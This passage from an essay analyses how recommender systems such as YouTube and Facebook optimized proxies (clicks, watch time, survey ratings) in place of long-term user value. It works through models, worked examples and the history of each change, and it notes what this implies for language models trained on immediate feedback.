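# Delayed outcomes and proxy optimization in recommender systems, and what they predict for language models

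## Why recommender systems learn from stand-ins for user value

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a very large collection to show a person next. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, give Facebook's News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and YouTube's homepage as examples. People return to such systems for months or years, and a good one ought to leave them better off over that time. But the software learns from signals that arrive within seconds or days, such as a click, a minute of viewing or a "like". Large platforms have repeatedly chosen one such signal, found problems with it and switched to another. Developers who train language models on users' immediate reactions face a related difficulty, so the history of recommender systems is relevant to what they can expect.

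### From catalogue to feed

A platform with billions of posts cannot score every post for every visitor while a page loads, so it works in steps. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a quick retrieval step first cuts the catalogue to a few hundred candidates. This step does not need to rank them. Meta (2023) lists four stages for Instagram's Explore page: retrieval, two rounds of ranking and a final reranking.

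For each remaining candidate, a model predicts the probability of a click, a like or a comment from this user, or the expected minutes of viewing. It bases the prediction mostly on how similar users behaved towards similar items, and the record of behaviour is enormous. By the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's estimate, a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half the videos, generates data on more than half a million videos. Even so, the predictions are rough for any one person. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok.

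A formula then turns the predictions into a single score per item. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up a workshop with participants from seven large platforms, and they describe the core of the formula as a weighted sum:

score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(like) + w₃ · P(comment) + …

Real systems often add hundreds of further terms. The company chooses the weights, which strongly affect the ranking. In a hypothetical example, post A has a 10% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment, while post B has a 6% chance of a click and a 3% chance of a comment. If a comment counts as much as a click, A ranks first, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.09. If a comment counts five times as much, B ranks first, with 0.21 to A's 0.15.

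Platforms decide whether to launch a new model or a new set of weights by running an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares the results. Cunningham and colleagues say that launch tests usually last one to two weeks and typically measure clicks, impressions (items shown) and quality scores. Some teams also keep a "holdback" group without the new features for six to twelve months. Early signals therefore affect both the ranking score and the decision to launch, and a short test can mislead even when the score is sensible. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms, such as its penalty for clickbait. After one month, these users were more active than the rest by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, they were less active. A two-week test would probably have favoured removing those terms.

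### Value, outcome and proxy

True user value is what a user gains from a system over time, as the user would judge it with the results known. Nobody observes it directly, but a platform that waits can observe a delayed outcome, which is a result that becomes visible only long after the action that helped cause it. One example is whether a listener still follows a podcast two months after the app suggested it. The time between the action and the observation is called the resolution delay. A proxy is an early signal that the platform optimizes in place of the outcome that matters.

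The most common proxies are forms of engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, viewing time, likes, comments and shares. (YouTube, in an overview for its viewers, uses "engagement" only for viewing time and puts clicks under "appeal" and likes under "satisfaction".) Systems use engagement because every post in a feed yields some of it immediately, but there is no good way to measurably connect a decision about one post to its long-term effect, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

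Ranking by predicted engagement also brings people back. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent over the next three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these results, add that the ordinary feeds in such comparisons use much besides engagement predictions, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to those predictions. The results also cover only time spent and return visits, not whether people were glad to have spent the time.

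Treating time spent as a sign of value assumes that behaviour reveals preference. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, distinguish what users say they want and value (stated preferences) from what their behaviour suggests (revealed preferences). Their 20 participants, Americans aged 19 to 24, said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a rating service, scores as unreliable. The researchers had screened out volunteers who showed no such gap, so the study describes how people with this gap experience it but cannot show how common it is.

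Ranking by users' stated preferences instead of engagement changes what a feed contains. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports a simulation that scored about twenty tweets per user by the user's answer to each ("yes", "indifferent" or "no") and kept the ten highest-scoring. The tweets in the resulting timeline expressed less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility towards political out-groups than those in the engagement-ranked timeline.

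Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can misread what its users want even if it cares only about their happiness and not about advertising revenue. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, thinking the guest loves chips, when the guest was hoping the bowl would go away. In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side continues to the next with probability p; otherwise the reflective side decides. The reflective side still wants more after each item with probability q, and once it has had enough, it gains nothing from further items. The average session therefore contains 1/(1 − q) welcome items and p/(1 − p) unwelcome ones.

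In an invented example, each welcome item is worth 3 to the user, and every item takes time that would have been worth 1 elsewhere. With q = 0.8 and p = 0, sessions average 5 items, for a net gain of 10. A change to the platform's ranking then doubles sessions to 10 items. The net gain doubles to 20 if this happened because q rose to 0.9, but halves to 5 if it happened because p rose to 5/6. An A/B test of session length would show the same result in both cases, however large the sample.

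### Why platforms cannot simply train on value

Four obstacles make it hard for recommender systems to learn from user value directly instead of from a proxy. Most real cases involve all four, so they are easy to confuse, but they have different causes.

One reason is that the outcomes that matter arrive late. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will listen to repeatedly over 60 days, but a newly released show has no 60-day record, as Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Impatient Bandits*. A bigger audience does not shorten the wait. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019) add, in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, that the harm from a delay depends on how many predictions a system makes about an item before any feedback on it arrives, not on calendar time. For a popular new item, a week's delay can mean millions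 of predictions. Surrogate methods are meant to ease this problem by statistically predicting the late outcome from early measurements.

Data on user value is also sparse. Platforms can ask people what they think of an item, but surveys reach only a small fraction of users and of the items they see. Controls such as "see less like this" are available to everyone, but Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms at most a few percent of users use them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a policy brief, regards preferences that users set for themselves as the most robust evidence available, but concedes that only a fraction of users set any. This scarcity is separate from the problem of delay, because nearly every video would lack a survey response even if every response came as soon as the video ended.

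It is also hard to tell what deserves credit when a listener has a good two months. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) ask whether the credit should go to the recommendation that introduced a podcast, to later ones that brought it up again, or to the playlist that came before the discovery. They compare estimating one recommendation's long-term effect to measuring the effect of a single unhealthy meal on lifetime health.

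Cunningham and colleagues found that changing how a platform ranks content typically moves broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 at the conventional 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group. The required number grows with the inverse square of the effect, so if one recommendation accounts for a thousandth of the total, the experiment needs a million times as many people. That is about 6.3 billion per group, which is close to the world's population. This calculation is rough, since the effect is surely not divided so evenly among recommendations, but platforms plainly cannot learn the value of single recommendations by comparing groups of users in this way.

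Finally, people disagree about what value is. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) challenges the standard justification of recommenders, that a good recommendation satisfies the user's preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues favor the user's reflective preferences, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute similarly favors "deliberative, forward-looking" aspirations. When Kim and colleagues asked participants to build an ideal news feed for an imagined person, the participants gave accuracy and diversity heavy weight but traded them off against entertainment and relevance. Defining value by the user's own judgement in hindsight is a defensible position in this dispute, but it leaves out a feed's effects on anyone other than its user.

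Getting results immediately would remove only one of these obstacles, the delay. We can use a small model to determine how much harm a proxy can do even when there is no delay.

### An illustration: quality and bait

Give every item in a catalogue two features. Its quality q is whatever benefits the user. Its bait b is whatever attracts the user without benefit, such as a misleading headline or the lurid thumbnails that flourished on YouTube before the company turned from clicks to watch time in 2012. Measure both from their averages, so that each has mean zero, and let them vary independently, with normal distributions of variance 1 for quality and s for bait. The proxy rewards both features, and bait does harm at a rate c:

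P = q + b

V = q − cb

The platform sees P and wants to know V. Since q and b are independent, the variance of P is 1 + s, of which quality supplies 1 and bait supplies s. The best estimate divides an observed P in the same proportion:

E[q | P] = P/(1 + s)

E[b | P] = sP/(1 + s)

Subtracting c times the expected bait from the expected quality gives the expected value of an item with a given proxy score:

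E[V | P] = P(1 − cs)/(1 + s)

If c = 0.5 and s = 1, the standard deviation of P is √2, so an item two standard deviations above average has P = 2.83. On average, half of that is quality and half is bait, so the item's expected value is 1.41 − 0.5 × 1.41 = 0.71. An average item has value 0, so ranking by the proxy helps users here.

However, creators learn what a ranking rewards and change what they make, which is the supply response. Suppose that some of them turn to bait and s rises to 4, while quality, the formula, its weights and the users stay the same. An item two standard deviations up now has P = 4.47, made up on average of 0.89 quality and 3.58 bait, and its expected value is 0.89 − 0.5 × 3.58 = −0.89. The items at the top of the ranking now have the lowest expected value, and a random pick, with expected value 0, would serve users better. The expected value of a high-ranked item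 becomes negative when s exceeds 1/c, which is 2 here. This is proxy exploitation, in which the proxy rises because of features that lower the outcome it stands for.

It is doubtful that quality and clickbait vary independently. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) analyse a game in which competing creators choose how much quality and how many "gaming tricks" to put into their content. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort, and users refuse content that leaves them worse off than their alternatives. In equilibrium, quality and tricks are positively correlated, and the researchers found the same correlation in a Twitter dataset. This makes some sense, because creators who add tricks must also add quality to keep their audience.

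Such a correlation delays the sign change in the small model but doesn't prevent it. When the correlation between q and b is 0.5 and c is still 0.5, the sign changes at s ≈ 2.8 instead of 2. Immorlica and colleagues find a similar result in a richer model, where ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations. Once creators have adapted, it can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality.

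The derivation does not involve time, so the proxy would turn harmful at the same value of s even if every outcome arrived within a second. Delay affects how soon the platform can find out. If the platform updates a model daily and outcomes take 60 days, it makes 60 updates using only early signals before the first outcome arrives. Suppose s climbs steadily from 1 to 4 over those 60 days. It passes 2 on day 20, and from then on the ranking promotes items that do harm on average. The first outcomes arrive on day 60, but they are for items users saw on day 0, when proxy and value still rose together. Outcomes for the items shown on day 20 arrive on day 80. By then the ranking has been harming users on average for 60 days, while every outcome the platform had collected supported the proxy.

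## From clicks to watch time, 2008 to 2016

YouTube began building its recommendation system in 2008. The engineer Cristos Goodrow wrote on YouTube's blog that the first version ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same "Trending" page. Few people watched those videos, and most viewing came from searches or from links on other sites. When Goodrow took over search and recommendations in early 2011, his team valued views above everything else. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) recounts that the engineers used machine learning to maximize clicks, and that the number of views rose sharply.

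### Misleading titles and thumbnails

Before clicking on a video, a viewer sees little more than its title and thumbnail. Creators could therefore gain views with clickbait, meaning a title, headline or image that attracts clicks by misdescribing the content or withholding what it is about. Goodrow's example is a search for footage of a recent fight. YouTube might recommend a video with a punch in its thumbnail and a knockout in its title, but the video showed a man in his living room talking about the fight. Someone who opened four such videos before finding the footage produced five views instead of one. Bad recommendations could thus increase views, which the team was trying to raise.

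This failure arose because YouTube's ranking gave no weight to what happened after the click, and it had little to do with delay. A viewer who wanted the fight knew within seconds that the video was something else, and YouTube could observe the viewer leaving almost as soon as it observed the click. Even so, the company took a while to act. Goodrow dates the lesson to 2011, and *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blog post retelling the investor John Doerr's account, adds that Goodrow needed six months to win the argument inside the company.

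### The switch of March 2012

On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time, the minutes a user spends watching recommended videos, the deciding factor in what it recommended. Views fell by about 20% in a day. Some creators called the company to say the site was broken. One told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow told Business Insider that this creator's videos were misleading.

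If views fall by 20%, the average view has to lengthen by 25% to keep total viewing the same. It is unclear whether it did. In a post to creators that year, YouTube said that total watch time rose immediately and kept rising. But Softpedia (2012) reported in May that views had been falling since January and that total time on the site was down, although the average view had lengthened by 17%, from 3.39 minutes to 3.95. If views were down by 20%, total viewing would have been about 7% below its January level. Softpedia also put views at about the level of a year earlier, when the average was 2.96 minutes, so total viewing must have grown by about a third over the year. Business Insider reported that the average rose from one minute to four over roughly the same period, which is hard to reconcile with Softpedia's numbers.

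Even if YouTube's version is right, it shows only that a ranking built to raise watch time did so. Goodrow argued that continuing to watch "seemed like a better estimate" of value than clicking repeatedly. That is plausible, and he also found that just as many people visited the site as before, which suggests that the change did not drive them away. But neither he nor the company reported comparing watch time with what viewers thought of the videos afterwards.

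YouTube also had commercial reasons to prefer watch time. In its post to creators, the company noted that the average household watched several hours of television a day and that YouTube had a lot of growing to do by comparison. Longer viewing also left more room for advertisements. These reasons don't make watch time a bad proxy, but they would have given YouTube reason to adopt it even if it tracked viewers' satisfaction only loosely.

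### Facebook and the time after the click

Facebook had a similar problem with links to news articles. *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) announced the company's measures against headlines that urge people to click without telling them much about what they will see. Posts with these headlines got many clicks, so the ranking showed them to more people and placed them higher, which got them more clicks. When Facebook asked people which headlines they preferred, 80% of the time they chose ones that helped them decide whether to read the article. The announcement does not say how many people Facebook asked.

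Facebook then added two signals to the ranking. One was how long people spent away from Facebook after clicking a link. If they came straight back, they had probably not found what they wanted. The other was the ratio of clicks to likes and comments, on the theory that an article was not worth opening if many people opened it but hardly anyone discussed it. Both signals arrive within minutes. Facebook still treated clicks as evidence. In the same announcement, El-Arini and Tang defended a preference for one link format over another by noting that the preferred format had received twice as many clicks.

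Chartbeat's *On the Facebook News Feed Algorithm Changes* quotes a tweet in which Matt Galligan of Circa, a news service that specialized in very short articles, called the use of reading time short-sighted. He said that Circa aimed for brevity but its articles were not clickbait. He had a point, because a reader who gets the answer in twenty seconds and returns to Facebook has a reading time much like that of a reader who was tricked into clicking. The ratio of clicks to comments could in principle distinguish the two, but few people comment.

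Facebook kept making changes of this kind. In 2015 it began to consider how long users spent reading articles inside the feed, even if they did not like or comment on them, and in early 2016 it began to measure the time they spent with particular stories, according to Fortune (2016). In August 2016, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *News Feed FYI*, announced a further reduction of clickbait. This time, as Poynter (2016) reported, the company defined it by the headline, as one that intentionally leaves out crucial information. This definition avoids Galligan's objection, because a short article can have an informative headline. It also suggests that two years of measuring time had not solved the problem. (Facebook's larger change came in 2018, with a formula built on weighted interactions.)

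### How YouTube predicted watch time

To rank by watch time, a platform has to predict it for videos the user has not yet seen. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube did this. The system used one neural network to retrieve videos and another to rank them.

Covington and colleagues at YouTube write that they rarely observe whether a user was satisfied and have to rely on noisy behaviour instead. YouTube had "like" buttons and surveys, but it had far more viewing records, so they trained the first network to predict what people would watch. They drew the same number of training examples from every user so that a small group of very active viewers would not dominate. They found that the choice of what to predict made a large difference in A/B tests, and that tests on stored data predicted those results poorly. But the A/B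 tests measured clicks, watch time and other engagement, so YouTube was using engagement both to train the system and to judge whether the training had worked.

The ranking network used a modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no events such as clicks. The model gives each impression a score z and turns it into a probability p, so that the odds are

p/(1 − p) = eᶻ

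In the ordinary version, every impression counts once in training. Suppose N impressions look alike to the model and users click on k of them. The learned odds are then k/(N − k). YouTube changed the weights: a clicked impression counts in proportion to its watch time T, and an unclicked one still counts once. For the same N impressions, training now minimizes

L = −(ΣT) log p − (N − k) log(1 − p)

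where ΣT is the total watch time of the k clicked impressions. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = ΣT/(N − k)

So p no longer represents the probability of a click, and the odds are total watch time divided by the number of unclicked impressions. What YouTube wants is total watch time divided by all impressions, ΣT/N, which is the expected watch time per impression, E[T]. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, show that the two are close when clicks are rare. Divide the top and bottom of the fraction by N, and write r for the click rate k/N:

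odds = E[T]/(1 − r) = E[T](1 + r + r² + …) ≈ E[T]

*Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) assumes that a click rate of 1% is typical for YouTube. At that rate, the odds overestimate expected watch time by about 1%. The summary explains that when a user arrives, the system only has to compute the odds, eᶻ, for each candidate and sort by them.

An invented example shows how much this changes the ranking. Three videos each get 1,000 impressions:

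| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Learned odds | Minutes per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| Medium | 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.211 | 0.200 |
| Long | 20 | 12 | 240 | 0.245 | 0.240 |

Ranking by watch time reverses the ranking by clicks, moving the long video to first place and the bait to last. Demoting the bait is clearly an improvement, since most people who clicked on it left within about half a minute. It is less clear that the long video should rank above the medium one. It interested fewer than half as many people, and it leads only because each of them stayed three times as long.

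The approximation is also inaccurate when clicks are common, and the error favours videos with high click rates. Suppose a fourth video gets 500 clicks of 0.4 minutes each. Its expected watch time per impression is 0.2 minutes, the same as the medium video's, but its odds are 200/500 = 0.4, which would rank it first. *CREAD* (2024) points out that the original method does not work on TikTok and similar apps, where each video fills the screen and plays automatically. There are no unclicked impressions, so N − k is zero and the odds are undefined. Zhan and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, adapted the method by treating the 40% of views with the longest watch times as clicks. At 40% the error is too large to ignore, so they had to correct for it.

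### Longer videos

Creators reacted within months. According to YouTube's 2012 post, some were making their videos longer to collect more watch time, while others were making them shorter so that more viewers would reach the end. YouTube warned both groups that this could backfire. It said it was optimizing for the length of the whole viewing session, and that a comedy sketch that drags on would lose its audience.

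This advice was only partly right. Suppose the medium video in the table runs for four minutes and everyone who clicks watches all of it. The creator then pads it to eight minutes, and half of the viewers leave at the four-minute mark while the other half stay to the end. The average view is now six minutes, the odds rise to 300/950 = 0.316, and the video overtakes the long one. Padding improves a video's ranking as long as the average viewer stays beyond the point where the shorter version would have ended, because the method that Covington and colleagues published weights each click by the watch time of that one video. A ranking based on whole sessions would be harder to exploit, because minutes that the padding takes from the next video would not count as a gain.

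Tubefilter (2018) describes a Pew Research Center study that followed YouTube's recommendations on 174,117 "random walks", each starting from a random video on a popular English-language channel. The recommended videos became progressively longer and more popular. The study had no comparison from before 2012, so it cannot show that watch time was the cause. Kuaishou's data are more informative because they cover a change over time. Zhan and colleagues found, in more than 20 billion views, that people watch longer videos for longer, and that the app's impressions shifted towards long videos over 11 months. They attribute the shift to the goal of maximizing watch time. The shift also reinforces itself, because the model is trained on more examples of whatever the app has already been showing. Weighted logistic regression makes this worse by giving the longest views the most weight in training,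 and *Tree based Progressive Regression Model for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-video Recommendation* (2023) also warns of severe bias from the weighting.

Two separate things distort watch time as a measure of interest, according to *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023). Interested viewers watch long videos for longer, and uninterested viewers also watch for a while before they give up. If a share m of viewers is interested in a video, its expected watch time is

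E[W] = m · (average time if interested) + (1 − m) · (average time if not)

and both averages depend on the video's length. Suppose that a one-minute video holds interested viewers for 50 seconds and others for 5, while a ten-minute video holds them for 240 and 20 seconds. If the short video interests 80% of viewers and the long one only 20%, the short one gets 41 seconds on average and the long one 64. The long video wins even though four out of five viewers did not want it.

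Zhan and colleagues' correction groups the training data by video length. Within each group, it replaces each view's watch time with its percentile, so a 20-second view might be at the 90th percentile among very short videos and the 10th among long ones. A single model learns to predict these percentiles. To rank a new video, the system predicts its percentile and converts that back into time using the distribution of watch times for videos of similar length.

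On Kuaishou data, this method ordered about 71.5% of random pairs of views correctly, compared with 69.4% for weighted logistic regression and 68.4% for a model that predicted watch time directly. Weighted logistic regression ordered more pairs correctly than direct prediction, but its average error was more than twice as large. In a 24-hour live test with more than 15 million users in each group, total watch time was 0.75% higher with the method than with direct prediction. Kuaishou's improvements usually add about 0.1%, and the company adopted the method.

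However, this corrects the prediction but leaves the goal unchanged. The last step converts percentiles back into time, so a long video that does moderately well within its group can still rank above a short one that nearly everybody finished. The researchers intended this because they consider the direct effect of length on watch time natural and worth keeping. They also judged success by total watch time over a single day. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly, so the test provides no evidence that users valued the new selection more or less than the old one.

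*Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) goes further and tries to replace observed watch time with the time a user would want to watch a video if it were long enough. Observed watch time is this quantity cut off at the video's actual length. If a user is interested enough to watch ten minutes of either of two videos, the system records four minutes for a four-minute video and ten minutes for a half-hour one, although the interest is the same. Ranking videos by how long users would want to watch them would no longer reward length itself. The system can't observe this time for viewers who reached the end, so it has to infer how much longer they would have stayed.

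### A billion hours a day

In autumn 2012, YouTube turned watch time from a ranking signal into a target for the whole company. Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* reports that YouTube's chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his lieutenants set out to raise viewing tenfold, to a billion hours a day, by the end of 2016. That would equal about 20% of the time people spend watching television. When Susan Wojcicki became chief executive in 2014, YouTube was about a third of the way there. According to a column in MediaPost, she supported the goal because it was clear and measurable and would energize people. YouTube reached a billion hours a day in 2016, according to Scroll.in's *YouTube users watch more than a billion hours of video every day*.

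A tenfold rise in four years requires growth of nearly 80% a year. Better recommendations can contribute, but so can features that make it easier to keep watching than to stop. Autoplay, for example, starts another video when one ends, so viewers have to act to stop rather than to continue. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, autoplay would raise p, the probability of continuing on impulse, so the added watch time would come only from unwelcome videos.

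In February 2026, Goodrow was questioned in a Los Angeles court about the billion-hour goal and autoplay, as part of a 20-year-old woman's lawsuit against YouTube and Meta over social media addiction. Her lawyer argued that such features kept users on a treadmill. Goodrow replied that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value, according to The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*. This may well be his view of the current system, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2012 post, in which YouTube told creators that it suggested the videos that most increased viewing time. YouTube has since appealed the jury's verdict, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

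### Sensational videos and the 2015 demotion

Ranking by watch time worked well against videos that viewers abandon, but not against sensational videos that they keep watching. In 2015, YouTube noticed sensational tabloid content on users' homepages and began to demote it. Critics soon raised the same concern about political videos. The Markup (2022) reports that Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, collected YouTube's recommendations on the eve of the 2016 US presidential election. More than 80% of the recommended videos favoured Donald Trump, whether the initial search was for "Trump" or "Clinton", and Chaslot described many of them as divisive and fake.

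His count shows what YouTube recommended after two searches, but not that watch time was the reason. Goodrow disputes the general charge. He writes on YouTube's blog that the company has found no evidence that videos close to breaking its rules are more engaging on average, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than other videos. But an average over all uploads is the wrong comparison, because a ranking selects the few videos with the highest predictions. These could include many sensational ones even if the typical sensational video attracts hardly anyone.

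Goodrow's better argument is that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-type videos, he reports, watch time rose by 0.5% over 2.5 months, relative to when the company placed no limits on them. This is the company's own figure, and he does not give a margin of error, the number of users or weekly results. He also does not say whether YouTube compared two groups of users or two periods. Comparing two periods would be worthless, because YouTube told Business Insider in 2015 that watch time had been growing by 50% a year, or about 9% in 2.5 months, and nobody could distinguish a 0.5% effect from that growth. The figure is informative only if YouTube left the ranking unchanged for a comparable group.

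If it did, the result is surprising. The tabloid videos had presumably reached homepages because the system predicted a lot of watch time for them, so demoting them should have reduced watch time. The predictions may have been wrong, or they may have been right about each video but missed a slower effect, in which people who saw fewer of these videos on their homepage came back more often or watched more of other things.

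Under the second explanation, the measured effect of the demotion depends on when the team measures it. Suppose the demotion lowers watch time by 0.5% at first, and the effect then rises steadily to a gain of 0.5% after 11 weeks. The effect would not turn positive until halfway through the sixth week. A team that stopped the test after two weeks would see a loss of about 0.3% and, if it trusted that result, would put the tabloid videos back. Goodrow gives no early measurement, so we don't know whether anything like this happened at YouTube. Facebook's two-year experiment with fewer quality terms is stronger evidence that such reversals occur.

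Delay may therefore explain the tabloid problem, but it cannot explain clickbait. Evidence that clickbait had misled viewers was available within seconds, but view counts didn't reflect it, so YouTube needed a new metric. For tabloid content, a longer test of watch time might have been enough. But even a longer test would measure only how much people watch. If a genre permanently raised watch time and left viewers feeling worse, it would still do well however long the test ran.

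Goodrow says he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language on YouTube. Either use of the time adds the same hours to total watch time. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube changed its recommendation system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measures partly by asking viewers. YouTube came to measure "valued watch time", the time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five.

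## Satisfaction surveys as a training signal, 2016 to 2026

YouTube can measure watch time from its logs, but it has to survey viewers to measure valued watch time. According to YouTube's blog, the survey asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. If the rating is low or high, YouTube also asks why.

Nobody fills in a survey for every video, so YouTube uses the answers it gets to train a model that predicts how everyone else would have answered. It tests the model on answers held out of training. The ranking system then uses the predicted ratings alongside clicks, watch time, shares, likes and dislikes, and the weight of each signal varies from person to person. If someone shares every video, including those they rate at one star, the system gives their shares little weight.

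YouTube does not give a formula for valued watch time, but a simple estimate is a video's expected watch time multiplied by the probability that a viewer would give it four or five stars. In the earlier invented example, the long video earned 0.24 minutes per impression and the medium one 0.20. If half of the long video's viewers and 80% of the medium one's would rate it that highly, their valued watch times are 0.12 and 0.16, so the medium video now ranks higher. But an hour that earns four stars still counts sixty times as much as a minute that earns five, so creators can gain by padding a video if its rating stays at four.

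Accounts differ slightly on when YouTube began to focus on satisfaction. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) cites a spokeswoman who dated the change to 2016. Arab News reported in late 2017 that the survey-based feature had arrived that January. Both can be right if YouTube started with likes and shares and added the survey predictions later. By the end of 2017, YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its 1.5 billion users. One version of the survey asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, traced the idea to a video of a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace. He thought the video was really good, but nothing in YouTube's data recorded how much he liked it.

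YouTube's chief goal was still to maximize viewing time, according to Arab News. In 2019, people familiar with the company's plans told Bergen and Shaw about a new internal measure called "quality watch time", which affected recommendations, search results, advertising and payments to creators. YouTube had not decided how to define it. The company now tells creators on its help pages that its algorithm aims to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction", but in the surveys it lists among its signals, viewers rate individual videos.

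### What a rating adds to viewing time

The model of Kleinberg and colleagues shows why a rating can help. As before, p is the probability that a user continues on impulse, and q is the probability that the reflective side still wants more. If a welcome item is worth v and the same time elsewhere is worth W, the user's expected net utility U from a session is

U = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side also decides whether to visit at all, and it stays away if U is negative. Suppose that q = 0.8, v = 1.5 and W = 1, and that a platform makes its content steadily more "moreish", which is the researchers' word for a higher p:

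| p | Items per session | Unwelcome items | Net utility | Share of items that are welcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 68% |
| 0.75 | 0 (user stays away) | – | 0 | – |

Sessions lengthen by nearly half while the user loses almost all of the benefit, and then the user quits "cold turkey". A platform that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until the user left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the value that maximizes session length leaves the user with zero net utility.

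Moreish content is not always bad for users, because what appeals to the impulsive side may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v rises with p, with v = 1.5 + 0.8p. Net utility now peaks at 3.5 when p = 0.5 and sessions average six items. But sessions keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.86, where they average eleven items and the user again gains nothing. A platform that optimizes for session length therefore has no reason to stop raising p at 0.5, where users are best off.

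Ratings could provide that reason. If users rate welcome items highly and unwelcome ones poorly, the share of high ratings in the table falls from 100% to 68% as p rises to 0.7. If sessions had lengthened because q rose, with p still at zero, the share would have stayed at 100%. Valued watch time counts only the five welcome items in each of the first three rows. Because time on low-rated videos counts as zero instead of being subtracted, a platform that maximized valued watch time would neither gain nor lose by raising p.

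All this assumes that users answer surveys with their reflective side. They probably do when asked about a video they watched last week, but they may answer impulsively when the survey is a button under a video that is still playing.

Survey data also provide some direct evidence that ratings and viewing differ. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, analysed more than two million survey answers from a commercial platform. Items with higher ratings had a higher median completion ratio (the share of an item's length that the user stays for), but people who completed the same share often gave quite different ratings. Some of that spread must be noise, since one person may give a video four stars and another who likes it equally may give it five, but the rest is information about satisfaction that completion does not capture.

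### From answers to a ranking

A ranking model that uses surveys has to predict several kinds of behaviour. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes such a model at a large video platform. The model predicts engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (Elfrink, 2019) identifies the platform as YouTube.

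Training one network on all these tasks can cause trouble, because changes that improve its click predictions may worsen its rating predictions. Zhao and colleagues use a design called Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts. Several small networks, the "experts", process the same information about the user and the video. Each task k then has a "gate" that decides how much to use each expert:

fₖ(x) = gₖ₁(x) · e₁(x) + gₖ₂(x) · e₂(x) + …

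Here e₁ and e₂ are the experts' outputs, and the gate's weights for each task add up to one. Similar tasks can share experts, while others can use different ones. A small side network estimates how much a video's position on the page contributed to a click, so that a prominent position doesn't inflate the main network's estimate of interest.

Engineers still tune the weights in the final score by hand, as Elfrink explains, so even with better predictions they have to decide how many minutes of viewing a high rating is worth. If they give the satisfaction prediction a small weight, even an accurate prediction will hardly change what people see.

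Christakopoulou and colleagues at Google instead put satisfaction into the training target. Their recommender uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards that follow its actions. The method they use, REINFORCE, adjusts the probability of each recommendation according to a sum of the rewards that follow it:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is below one, so later rewards count for less. Each reward r would normally measure engagement, but the researchers make it a function of both engagement and satisfaction. They leave open how to combine the two.

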